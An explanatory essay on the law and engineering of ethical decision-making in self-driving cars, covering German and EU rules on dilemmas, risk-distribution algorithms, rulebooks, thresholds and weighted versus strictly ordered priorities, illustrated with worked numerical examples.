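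Other parts of the German provision concern the check stage directly. According to the Library of Congress's English summary (2021), the car must enter a minimal-risk state if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The car must also check any manoeuvre that its remote human supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and enter the minimal-risk state instead.

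The German ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) requires the car to avoid collisions by detecting people, animals and objects, predicting their movements, weighing the risks to all the legal interests involved and choosing a suitable manoeuvre. The car must assume that other vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², a limit that plays the same role as b_max in RSS.

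Under the ordinance, a car that can save its passengers' lives only by endangering people outside also may not treat those people's protection as less important. Kirchmair traces this rule to a remark by a Mercedes representative that the company's cars would put their occupants first. A car may give both groups equal weight, since the rule doesn't require it to favor outsiders.

### The Ethics Commission behind the law

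These provisions go back to an Ethics Commission that the German government appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the Commission, whose members included lawyers and philosophers. It published its rules in 2017. Rule 2 puts the protection of people above all utilitarian considerations, and Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. According to Rule 8, engineers cannot program genuine choices between one life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

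Rule 9 bans distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The Commission's members could not agree on the reasons for Rule 9. One argument came from a constitutional court ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. The opposing argument was that engineers write the software before anyone knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later harms. The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it thought that minimising the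 number of victims might be permissible where several people are already in immediate danger.

Parliament put the ban on personal characteristics into the Act and left out the ban on offsetting victims.

### Life against life

Kirchmair mainly criticizes the Act for this omission. When a car can no longer stop and will hit five people unless it steers into one person beside them, the Act neither requires nor forbids it to steer. If every impact is fatal, staying on course kills five people, choosing at random kills three on average, and steering kills one. Without a legal rule, the manufacturer decides, and Kirchmair argues that private companies have no right to make that decision.

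Most German legal scholars hold that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids trading one life for several. Kirchmair replies that shooting down a hijacked aircraft is a poor comparison, because it is certain to kill the passengers, while the outcomes of a car's decisions are uncertain. Road users also face similar risks, and if they had to choose a rule without knowing whether they would be in the larger or smaller group, they could reasonably choose to protect the larger. Kirchmair finds support for such a rule in the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights, but accepts that the Convention arguably neither requires nor forbids it.

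Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think the Act plausibly follows the Commission's position against offsetting lives, but they too want a clear statement. They also object that the Act never defines "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether obeying the law counts as one when a car must hit either a jaywalker or a law-abiding pedestrian. They agree with Kirchmair that companies lack the legitimacy to settle such questions.

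Discussions of these cases often cite the *trolley problem*. In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer from a track with five workers to a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later compared a bystander who diverts the tram with someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop it. Most people accept the first action and reject the second, although each kills one person and saves five. Foot and Thomson took such judgements as given and tried to explain them; they were not proposing a policy for machines.

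The Moral Machine experiment asked more than two million people online what a self-driving car should do in similar cases, and most preferred to save the larger group. Kirchmair regards this as relevant to lawmakers but not decisive, since the judgements that puzzled Foot and Thomson show that what people find acceptable depends on more than how many lives are saved.

### The European recommendations

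In September 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission made 20 recommendations on the ethics of self-driving cars. The group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of the risk management that a car does all the time. It said a car might have difficulty switching from its normal way of minimising risk to a special program for dilemmas. A car can seldom predict a collision with certainty, so it would also have to decide when the special program applies. The group offered no fixed solution for every dilemma and asked for the public to help find one.

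It recommended shared ethical principles for managing risk, and stated that no single principle is enough to decide how risk should be distributed. Pedestrians and cyclists should also have protection similar to that of other road users. This is hard to achieve because they suffer much more harm in the same collision.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles made some related requirements binding. Like the German rules, it bans weighting by personal characteristics and forbids treating people outside the car as less important than those inside. Under the regulation, the car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take into account how vulnerable road users are. A checker may therefore consider that someone is on a bicycle, but may not use that person's age to weigh their life against another's.

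### Five principles in one algorithm

The Munich algorithm applies these ideas in a planner. In each cycle, it generates many trajectories, calculates the risk to each person and sorts the trajectories into four levels. From lowest to highest, the levels contain trajectories that the car cannot physically follow, those that would lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest cost from the highest level that isn't empty.

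For valid trajectories, the cost includes risk, comfort and progress. If none is valid, the planner ranks the trajectories by risk alone. The cap on risk is therefore a hard constraint only when some trajectory can meet it. In one of the paper's examples, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap, so the car stays behind. If staying behind were impossible, the car could overtake.

The cap is the first of the five principles. The other four make up the risk cost:

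J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

The weights *w* set the influence of each term, and *n* is the number of people.

| Term | Principle | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Minimise overall risk | Sum of all risks R_i, divided by *n* |
| J_E | Treat people equally | Average difference in risk over all pairs of people |
| J_M | Give priority to the worst-off | Greatest harm H to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
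| J_R | Take account of responsibility | Sum of r_i·R_i, divided by *n*, where r_i is at least 0 and below 1 |

In the example with the van, J_B is 0.00250 for trajectory 1 and 0.00275 for trajectory 2, while J_E is 0.0030 for trajectory 1 and 0.0005 for trajectory 2. With equal weights, trajectory 2 has the lower, and so better, total for these two terms. Trajectory 1 would have the lower total only if the weight on overall risk (J_B) were more than ten times the weight on equality (J_E).

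Unlike the worst-off rule in the example, J_M ignores probability. Suppose the cyclist's harm in a collision would be 0.5 on both trajectories, with collision probabilities of 0.008 and 0.005, and that the passenger's harm would be lower. J_M is then the same for both, even though trajectory 2 is safer for the cyclist. Passing more slowly would lower J_M because it would reduce the harm. With γ = 1, J_M is 0.5, about 200 times as large as J_B, so equal weights do not give the principles equal influence, and the designer has to choose γ as carefully as the weights.

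The last term reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them. The algorithm considers three grounds for responsibility:

- **Breaking traffic rules.** The software calculates where each road user could lawfully go. If a collision could happen only outside that area, that person is responsible for it.
- **Bringing danger into traffic.** Motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because of their mass.
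- **Having had other options.** In a rear-end collision, for example, the vehicle behind is responsible.

This term can change which trajectory the planner chooses. In the example, if the car's own share *r* is above 0.25, the planner chooses trajectory 2 even when it considers only overall risk and responsibility.

The 2022 preprint leaves out the division by *n* in J_R. As written, its formula would reward the car for endangering a responsible person whenever *r* is greater than 1/*n*. With four people and *r* = 0.5, raising that person's risk by 0.001 would lower the sum of J_B and J_R by 0.00025 times the weight. This contradicts the stated aim of never increasing such a person's risk without a benefit. An engineer who adopts the formula should restore the division.

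Even with the division, the principle is open to dispute. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that it is fair and discourages people from stepping in front of cars that are certain to brake. But they acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. The principle would also give less weight to the risk of a child who runs into the road after a ball, unless the designer made an exception.

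### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios from Europe, the US and China, some recorded in real traffic and others built to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted all its principles equally. A selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Considering risk at all made everyone safer. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other road users at significantly lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. It moved some risk from them to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. They still faced higher risks than the car's occupants because a collision does them more harm.

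This comparison favours the ethical planner because it uses the same risk estimates that the planner was built to reduce. The simulated crashes are a more independent test. In those crashes, the total harm to all other road users combined was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but crashes were too rare to show whether the difference in risk leads to fewer injuries.

The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle and tested only the other four.

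### Risk from the other side

The algorithm calculates everyone's risk from what the car knows. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues argue that this is not enough to claim fairness. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in, it may calculate little risk because it can see the other vehicle well. But the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may move into its path.

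Their planner calculates two risks for each encounter. The first is based on the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second on an estimate of that person's uncertainty about the car. An *egoistic* setting minimises only the first, an *altruistic* setting only the second, and a *collective* setting their average. The researchers ran 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a motorway, with three levels of uncertainty for the other road users.

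Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it put the car in so much danger. Considering other people's perspectives didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merge, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. At the junctions, the collective setting reduced the distance the car covered by about 1%.

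These findings weaken the claim that a car treats people equally if its calculation gives them equal numbers. In the van example, trajectory 2 gives the cyclist a risk of 0.0025, which is below the cap of 0.0035. If the cyclist cannot see the car and might swerve, a calculation from the cyclist's perspective might give 0.0038, and the same cap would rule out the trajectory.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the five-principle algorithm for ignoring differences in how badly each side would be hurt. This seems mistaken, since the algorithm's harm formula uses both masses and treats unprotected people separately. Their criticism of how it handles uncertainty is justified, because the algorithm considers uncertainty only from the car's side.

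Their own method has a similar gap. Models of what other people know about a car are still at an early stage, so the researchers set those uncertainties by hand. A real car would have to estimate whether a cyclist has noticed it, and a wrong estimate could lead it to judge a dangerous merge fair.

### Who sets the cap

Every trajectory imposes some risk, so a cap of zero would prevent the car from driving. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set values for the cap or the weights. They want a consensus among all road users, and suggest that the settings might vary between countries, cultures or even individuals. Individual settings would let a passenger decide how much danger a cyclist must accept. That conflicts with Kirchmair's argument that the law should make such decisions, and a setting that favoured the passengers could also break the German rule on protecting outsiders.

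Societies already accept limits of this kind without stating them as risks. A speed limit, for example, balances the danger to people against the flow of traffic. A numerical cap on risk would make the balance explicit, so people outside the company could dispute it.

The German ordinance sets a benchmark for the total danger in an operating area but no cap for each trajectory. The authorities may approve an area only if the cars will not endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. Converting this benchmark into a cap for each trajectory requires knowing how often the car comes close to the cap. Suppose ordinary traffic seriously injures one cyclist in every ten million overtakings, and *R* is the probability of such an injury. A car that reached the cap at every overtaking would match ordinary traffic if the cap were 0.0000001. The example's cap of 0.0035 is 35,000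 times higher.

A cap on the risk of each trajectory also doesn't limit the total risk to one person. Hundreds of cars may pass a cyclist on a busy road in a morning, each within the cap. The regulator would have to allow for that repeated exposure when setting the cap.

### How good the harm estimates must be

Small errors can change the results in the example. If the car underestimates the harm to the cyclist by 15%, it calculates the risk on trajectory 1 as 0.0034 instead of 0.0040, and the trajectory meets the cap. If the true harm is more than a third higher than the estimate on both trajectories, trajectory 2 has the lower total risk, so even the planner that minimises total risk has chosen wrongly.

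Real errors could easily be that large. The harm formula leaves out much of what determines an injury, such as how the cyclist falls. The collision probabilities include only uncertainty about where others will go, not errors in perception and control, so a cyclist whom the detector misses has a calculated risk of zero. Kirchmair expects that cars may soon be able to count the people threatened by each of two manoeuvres, but probably not to predict which of them would suffer life-threatening injuries.

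The three forms of constraint differ in how accurate their harm estimates must be. A ban on using age needs no harm estimate. A cap works with an upper bound, so a cautious designer could assume the worst harm, H = 1, in every collision with a cyclist, and the cap would then limit only the collision probability. But this assumption causes more false rejections. With the probabilities assumed earlier, 0.008 and 0.005, a cap of 0.0035 would reject both trajectories. A distribution principle depends most on the estimates because it compares people, and overstating one person's harm can shift danger to another.

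### Extra caution near children

A child is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so a careful driver slows down near children. A self-driving car can do the same on a clear road without breaking the German ban on using age, which applies when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. Slowing down there makes the child safer without endangering anyone else.

The ordinance also requires the car to follow special speed rules in certain places, such as near schools and bus stops. Rules based on location protect children without requiring the car to estimate anyone's age, but they don't help a child playing on another street.

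The ban on weighting by personal characteristics is harder to apply when a prediction model uses age or a close substitute, such as height. Suppose the car must pass close to either a child or an adult, and the model predicts a higher collision probability for the child because children move unpredictably. This raises the child's calculated risk, so the planner steers the car towards the adult. Age has then influenced who is put at greater risk, even though the harm formula never used it. It is unclear whether this is a forbidden weighting or ordinary prediction, which the ordinance requires.

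A designer could have the car use the more cautious prediction to set its speed, and a prediction that ignores age for any choice between two people. This would keep the extra caution in normal driving. It would also let engineers test that changing a person's age never changes the choice, a test covered in a later section.

### The case against weighing lives

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford who worked on the question with Ford, rejects letting a car decide whose life is more valuable. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes starts from the duty of care that drivers owe one another under traffic law and court decisions. The car should obey traffic law unless it must break the law to avoid a collision, and it may not avoid a collision by violating its duty of care to someone else.

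If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane and no traffic is coming the other way, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid the cyclist. If there is oncoming traffic, the car must stay out of the oncoming lane and do everything else it physically can to avoid the collision. It tries to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else, and doesn't compare the cyclist's likely injuries with those of the people in the other lane.

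The checker could enforce this with distance and speed rules, which Gerdes compares to RSS. It wouldn't need to estimate the harm to every person, and people who follow traffic rules would know that a car won't deliberately endanger them to save a larger group. The five-principle algorithm gives less weight to the risk to someone who breaks a rule, but Gerdes holds that the car still owes that person its full effort.

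The approach works best when somebody has clearly violated a duty. In the example with the van, neither the passenger nor the cyclist has done anything wrong, and both trajectories may satisfy every duty in traffic law. The designer still has to decide how close to the cyclist the car may drive, and any distance allows some risk. Gerdes also mentions collisions that begin with a mechanical failure or a falling tree. If the car then has to choose between two equally uninvolved people, there is no wrongdoer with whom to resolve the conflict, and the duty of care alone doesn't determine where the car should steer.

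## Ordering the rules for cases where not all can be met

Suppose a van is parked in a self-driving car's lane. A solid line separates that lane from the oncoming lane, which is empty for now. The car can wait for the van to leave, squeeze past it, or swing wide around it. The checker scores each trajectory on three rules: keep a set clearance from obstacles, stay off the solid line, and avoid delay.

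| Trajectory | Clearance shortfall | Time over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |
| Pass close | 0.4 m | 2 s | 5 s |
| Pass wide | 0 m | 4 s | 6 s |

If the designer makes all three rules hard constraints, with a maximum delay of 30 seconds, the checker rejects every trajectory. Waiting takes too long, passing wide crosses the line, and passing close crosses the line and comes too near the van. The car then carries out its fallback manoeuvre and stops behind the van, which amounts to waiting. It is delayed by a minute to avoid four seconds over the line, although nobody decided that this was the better choice.

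The designer therefore has to say which rule gives way, using weights, a strict order of priority, or a rulebook.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum combines the three scores into one total, and the car takes the trajectory with the lowest total. The table shows the totals for three sets of weights. Each set has one weight per metre of shortfall, one per second over the line and one per second of delay.

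| Weights | Wait | Pass close | Pass wide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 4.6 | Pass wide |
| 10, 2, 0.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 8.6 | Wait |
| 5, 1, 0.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | Pass close |

Doubling the line weight makes the car wait, and halving the clearance weight makes it squeeze past. The weights set what amounts of missing clearance, time over the line and delay count as equally bad. In the first row, these are 10 cm, one second and ten seconds. The car switches from passing wide to waiting when the line weight reaches 1.35, and a designer can't use traffic law to decide whether 1.3 or 1.4 is right.

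In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for testing self-driving software, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) object that other benchmarks also sum collisions, progress and comfort into a single score. Such a score does not show which rule the designers meant to come first.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the computer compares trajectories on the top rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. Mathematicians call this *lexicographic* order, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. If the rules are ranked clearance, line, then delay, the first rules out passing the van closely and the second rules out passing it wide. The car therefore waits, even if the van stays all day, because no delay can outweigh even a moment over the line.

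A strict order needs no weights for trading one rule off against another, and an outsider can understand it quickly. But a tiny difference on a higher rule overrides a huge difference on a lower one. Suppose the designer reverses the last two rules, so that the car passes wide. If a measurement error then makes that trajectory appear to fall 1 cm short of the required clearance, the car goes back to waiting.

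Weights can reproduce a strict order exactly if each rule is simply kept or broken. Chang and colleagues' benchmark includes a measure that does this by giving each rule a weight of 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of rules below it. With three rules, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking both others.

This does not work for scores that vary by degree, because a long enough delay outweighs any finite weight, as in the first section's pedestrian example. With the other weights at 10 and 0.1, a line weight above 1.35 makes the car wait behind the van for 60 seconds. A ten-minute wait requires a line weight above 27.75, because below that, passing close has a lower total penalty than waiting.

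### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a more flexible method, which they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules, each with a violation score, and a priority order that may leave some rules unranked against each other. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which *x* does better. In symbols, where r(x) is the violation score of *x* under rule *r*, every rule *r* with r(x) > r(y) must have a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

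Trajectory *x* is *strictly better* than trajectory *y* if *x* is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*. A trajectory is *optimal* if no available trajectory is strictly better.

Suppose the designer ranks clearance above the other two rules and leaves line and delay unranked:

- **Pass wide against pass close.** Passing wide does worse on line and delay, but clearance outranks both, and passing wide does better on clearance. It is strictly better.
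- **Wait against pass close.** Waiting does worse only on delay, and again does better on clearance. It is strictly better.
- **Wait against pass wide.** Waiting does worse on delay and passing wide does worse on line. They tie on clearance, so no higher rule makes up for either disadvantage. Neither trajectory is at least as good as the other.

Waiting and passing wide are therefore both optimal, and the car needs a tie-break.

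Line and delay are *incomparable* in this rulebook because the designer has not said how they relate. If the designer had given them *equal rank*, the three comparisons would come out the same, since neither rule would outrank the other. But rules of equal rank share their position relative to all other rules, so anything that outranks one also outranks the other. The designer may also merge rules of equal rank into a single score, which Censi and colleagues do not allow for incomparable rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. Staying on the drivable part of the road and respecting the direction of the lane are an example of rules of equal rank.

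Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks without inadmissible trajectories, because a car has to do something even when every outcome is bad. The violation scores therefore have to distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. If a speed-limit rule scores only 0 or 1, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly gets no better score for slowing down sooner. They suggest scoring speeding as the time above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can no longer avoid the impact.

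### Breaking ties without undoing the order

Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can change a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference it already contains.

The designer can rank two unranked rules. If line outranks delay, the car waits, and if delay outranks line, it passes wide.

The designer can also merge rules of equal rank. If the designer gives line and delay equal rank and adds them with weights of 1 and 0.1, waiting scores 6.0 and passing wide scores 4.6, so the car passes wide. These are the same weights as in the first sum, but they now apply only to rules ranked below clearance, so changing them cannot make the car pass close.

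The third change is to add a rule at the bottom, such as passenger comfort. That would not settle the van example, because a bottom rule only matters when trajectories score the same on every rule above it. A new rule higher up could reverse existing preferences, so a company adapting its rulebook to another country has to recheck the order if it inserts a local rule near the top.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the fact that a designer can turn any rulebook into a strict order in this way. A trajectory that is optimal under the strict order is also optimal under the original rulebook, so the car's software can compute with a strict order even if the published rulebook leaves the order of some rules open.

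Even in simple scenes, the order of the rules greatly affects what the car does. In an example from Censi and colleagues, there is an obstacle in the lane, and the top rule is that it must not block the car's path. Staying behind the obstacle therefore ranks last among the car's options. Clearance and lane keeping both rank below the top rule, with no order set between them. If clearance is ranked higher, the car leaves its lane to pass, and if lane keeping is ranked higher, it stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle.

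They also divide collisions into those for which the car would be at fault and those for which it would not, and give priority to avoiding the first kind. Under this ordering, a car that cannot stop in time hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. If these were the top two rules, the car would also accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid causing a scrape itself. To prevent this, a designer would need to put a rule about severe injury above both.

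### Thresholds and uncertain outcomes

Wongpiromsarn's *risk-aware rulebooks* give each rule a threshold γ, below which all trajectories count as equally good. The violation score becomes

max(risk − γ, 0).

Suppose the designer keeps the strict order of clearance, line, delay and sets a threshold of 5 seconds on line crossing. Passing wide puts the car over the line for 4 seconds, so its line score falls to zero. It then ties with waiting on the first two rules and has a shorter delay, 6 seconds against 60, so the car passes wide. The threshold also removes the need for a tie-break if line and delay are unranked, because passing wide is better than waiting on delay and no worse on the other rules. The cap on individual risk in the previous section works similarly when the planner ignores differences below it.

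The word "risk" in the formula refers to uncertainty about what other people will do. Each trajectory can lead to several outcomes, with different violations, and the designer has to choose how to reduce them to one number:

- The **expected value** is the average violation, weighted by probability.
- The **worst case** is the largest violation that could occur.
- **Value at risk** (VaR) at 99% is the smallest level that the violation stays within at least 99% of the time.
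- **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) at 99% is the average violation in the worst 1% of cases.

VaR and CVaR measure *tail risk*, the danger from rare but bad outcomes. VaR marks only where the tail begins, while CVaR also accounts for how bad outcomes get beyond that point.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. One of them may step into the road, and is more likely to if the car slows down, because slowing can look like an invitation to cross. The violation score is the square of the impact speed. The probabilities are illustrative.

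| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Score if so | Expected value | Worst case | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently is almost eight times as risky as keeping speed when risk is measured by expected value, because it makes a collision ten times as likely and only slightly less severe. Slowing gently is safer when risk is measured by the worst case. Value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level is zero for all four trajectories, so it does not distinguish them.

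The threshold matters as much as the measure. The rules below pedestrian safety are lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are unranked against each other. Suppose these lower rules have thresholds of zero and the designer uses the worst case for pedestrian safety. The car brakes to a stop if the pedestrian safety threshold is also zero, slows gently if it is 175, and keeps its speed if it is 225. A threshold of 175 allows an impact with a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s (48 km/h), which is hard to defend without also limiting the probability of that impact. Using VaR at 99.9% with a threshold of zero limits the collision probability to at most 0.1%, and the car then keeps its speed.

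### Why preferences cannot run in a circle

A planner has no best choice if trajectory B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Some rules that look sensible produce this cycle. Suppose a designer ranks clearance above delay but has the planner ignore clearance differences of less than 10 cm between any two trajectories. A, B and C fall short of the required clearance by 0, 8 and 16 cm, and their delays are 25, 15 and 5 seconds. B beats A on delay, C beats B on delay, and A beats C on clearance.

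A fixed threshold of 10 cm avoids the problem. The clearance scores become 0, 0 and 6 cm, so A and B both beat C, and B beats A on delay.

Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook never produces such a circle, whatever its order. The main step is to show that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The argument can run as follows:

1. Take any rule *r* on which A does worse than C. The definition requires a higher rule on which A does better.
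2. Among *r* and the rules that outrank it, pick one on which the three scores are not all equal, but above which all three trajectories tie on every rule.
3. On this rule, A cannot do worse than B, because no higher rule could make up for it. For the same reason, B cannot do worse than C.
4. The three scores are not all equal, so A does better than C. The rule therefore cannot be *r* itself, and must be one that outranks it.

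Suppose the preferences formed a circle, with A strictly better than B, B strictly better than C, and C strictly better than A. Then B would be at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A, so B would be at least as good as A. This contradicts A being strictly better than B. Wongpiromsarn extends the result to risk-aware rulebooks, where each rule still gives each trajectory a single score of zero or more.

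The proof shows that the preferences are consistent, but not that they are good. A rulebook that ranked avoiding delay above avoiding collisions would also have no circular preferences.

### Computing the order in real time

A computer can apply a strict order to three candidate trajectories almost instantly. But a planner that searches a continuous range of movements has to solve one optimisation problem for each priority level and another for general performance, so with three levels it has to solve four problems in every cycle of the decision loop.

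Wongpiromsarn's algorithm works through the rules in order. If some trajectories stay within a rule's threshold, it keeps them all and goes on to the next rule. Otherwise it looks for the trajectories that exceed the threshold by the least. It can stop at any time and report how far from optimal its answer could be at each level.

In a simulated motorway merge, the first trajectory would have made the car behind brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the threshold in bad cases. The algorithm removed this excess in 0.66 milliseconds and reached its final trajectory within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude about 370 risk evaluations, each of which simulates many possible reactions by other drivers. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces these simulations, and its errors would then affect the result.

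The real-time controller that Hajieghrary and colleagues published in July 2026 avoids the repeated optimisation by approximating the order with *slack variables*. A slack variable *s* measures how far the car may exceed a limit. The controller replaces the hard condition g ≤ 0 with g ≤ s, where s ≥ 0, and adds a penalty of ρ·s². Some trajectory is then always available as far as these rules are concerned, at a price. The rules fall into four tiers with very different weights:

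| Tier | Weight ρ | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100,000,000 | Collisions, road edge |
| Legal | 100,000 | Speed limit, traffic lights, route |
| Comfort | 100 | Braking, jerk, sideways acceleration |
| Efficiency | 1 | Following distance |

Following distance, which RSS treats as a central safety rule, is in the lowest tier here.

To save computing time, all the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each of the 30 time steps. The slack has to cover the largest excess in the tier, and the other rules can then be exceeded by the same amount without adding to the penalty. The road-edge rule is in metres and the collision rule is in square metres, so a slack of 0.5 lets the car cross the road-edge limit by half a metre or reduce the 3 m collision buffer by about 8 cm.

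Because the penalties are squared, a small breach of a major rule can carry a lower penalty than a larger breach of a minor one. Crossing the road-edge limit by 1 cm gives a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.01² = 10,000, while exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s gives 100,000. If the controller had to do one or the other, it would cross the road-edge limit, even though that is the safety rule.

### How well the tiers worked

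Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Its average compliance with 16 safety and legal rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driving. Two simpler planners reached 91.8% and 91.5%. These percentages count every moment of a drive, including moments when a rule does not apply, so they are more useful for comparing planners than for judging how safe any of them is.

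The average masks drops in compliance of 2.9 percentage points for staying off surfaces that cars cannot cross, 2.3 for the speed limit and 2.1 for staying on the drivable surface. These drops were concentrated in the scenes where the car departed most from the human's path. The car did 2.6 points better than the human drivers on following distance.

To test whether the tiers helped, the researchers gave all four the same weight of 10,000, and the average gap to the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Raising all the weights to 100,000,000 widened the gap to 1.03, which suggests that the differences between the weights matter more than their size. The evidence is modest because the 95% confidence interval for the tiered controller's result runs from 1.07 points worse than the human drivers to 0.52 better.

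The controller also has no term for 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks. Without a time limit, its slowest calculation took 5.74 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, 11.9% of calculations ended early and returned the best answer found by then.

A follow-up from the same company, Torc Robotics, explains why squared penalties cannot reproduce a strict order exactly. Suppose breaking a rule by a small amount *s* brings a benefit of λ·s and a penalty of w·s², where w is the rule's weight. The penalty minus the benefit, w·s² − λ·s, is lowest at s = λ/(2w), so doubling the weight halves the breach but never removes it. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) shows that proportional penalties, which can enforce a single constraint exactly, can also match a whole strict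 order if the weights are right for the scene.

But the weights that reproduce the strict order change quickly. The researchers sampled 84 moments from recorded drives and calculated these weights where possible. No one set worked at every sampled moment of any drive. Weights calculated for one moment also worked at another in 85 of 219 comparisons. When the researchers sampled one drive ten times a second, only 9 of 82 sets still worked a tenth of a second later.

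One proposal is to use the weighted version most of the time and switch to the full calculation when a monitor detects that the weights have stopped working. The monitor caught only 55% of such cases. A manufacturer that publishes a strict order but runs a weighted controller should therefore measure how often the two disagree.

### Thresholds, context and authority

Thresholds may be as arbitrary as weights. With a 5-second threshold on line crossing, the car passes the van, but under the strict order it would wait indefinitely behind a lorry that took 5.5 seconds to pass. Thresholds can also weaken a rule. In Wongpiromsarn's merging example, the headway rule requires a three-second gap, but its threshold allows a shortfall of two seconds, so a gap that averages one second in the worst cases counts as full compliance.

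Thresholds are still easier to debate than weights. A police officer or a cyclist can dispute a rule such as "at most five seconds over a solid line", but few people have a view on how many seconds of delay are worth 10 cm of clearance. The sudden change at five seconds remains a problem, which a designer could reduce by making the threshold depend on the length of the obstacle.

Scoring violations also involves judgement. Chang and colleagues compare a clearance score based on the largest shortfall at any moment with one that adds up the shortfall over time. Suppose one trajectory is 0.4 m too close at a single moment, and another is 0.3 m too close at ten moments. The first scores worse on largest shortfall (0.4 against 0.3), but the second scores worse on the total (3.0 against 0.4). Two companies could therefore adopt the same rules in the same order and still build cars that behave differently,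 because they score violations differently.

The right order may also depend on the situation. An ambulance on an emergency call can reasonably cross a solid line to avoid delay, but a delivery car usually can't. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the second case as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But a deep puddle can also make a car lose grip, so it is impossible to tell from the manoeuvre alone which rule the software put first.

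A designer can write a separate order for each situation, but the car then has to recognise the situation correctly. The proof that preferences cannot be circular also holds only for a single fixed order. If the car reclassified the situation halfway past the van, it might start to pull back in. The designer would need another rule for when the order may change, such as one that allows changes only before a manoeuvre begins.

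Censi and colleagues think that national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities, and that developers should settle whatever it leaves open. In the van example, a regulator might rank clearance first and leave the rules on the line and delay unranked. The developer would then decide whether the car waits or crosses the line, which is the part other road users would notice. Kirchmair's objection to companies making life-and-death choices is weaker here because a minute's delay matters little, but it applies fully when the unranked rules concern injuries to different people.

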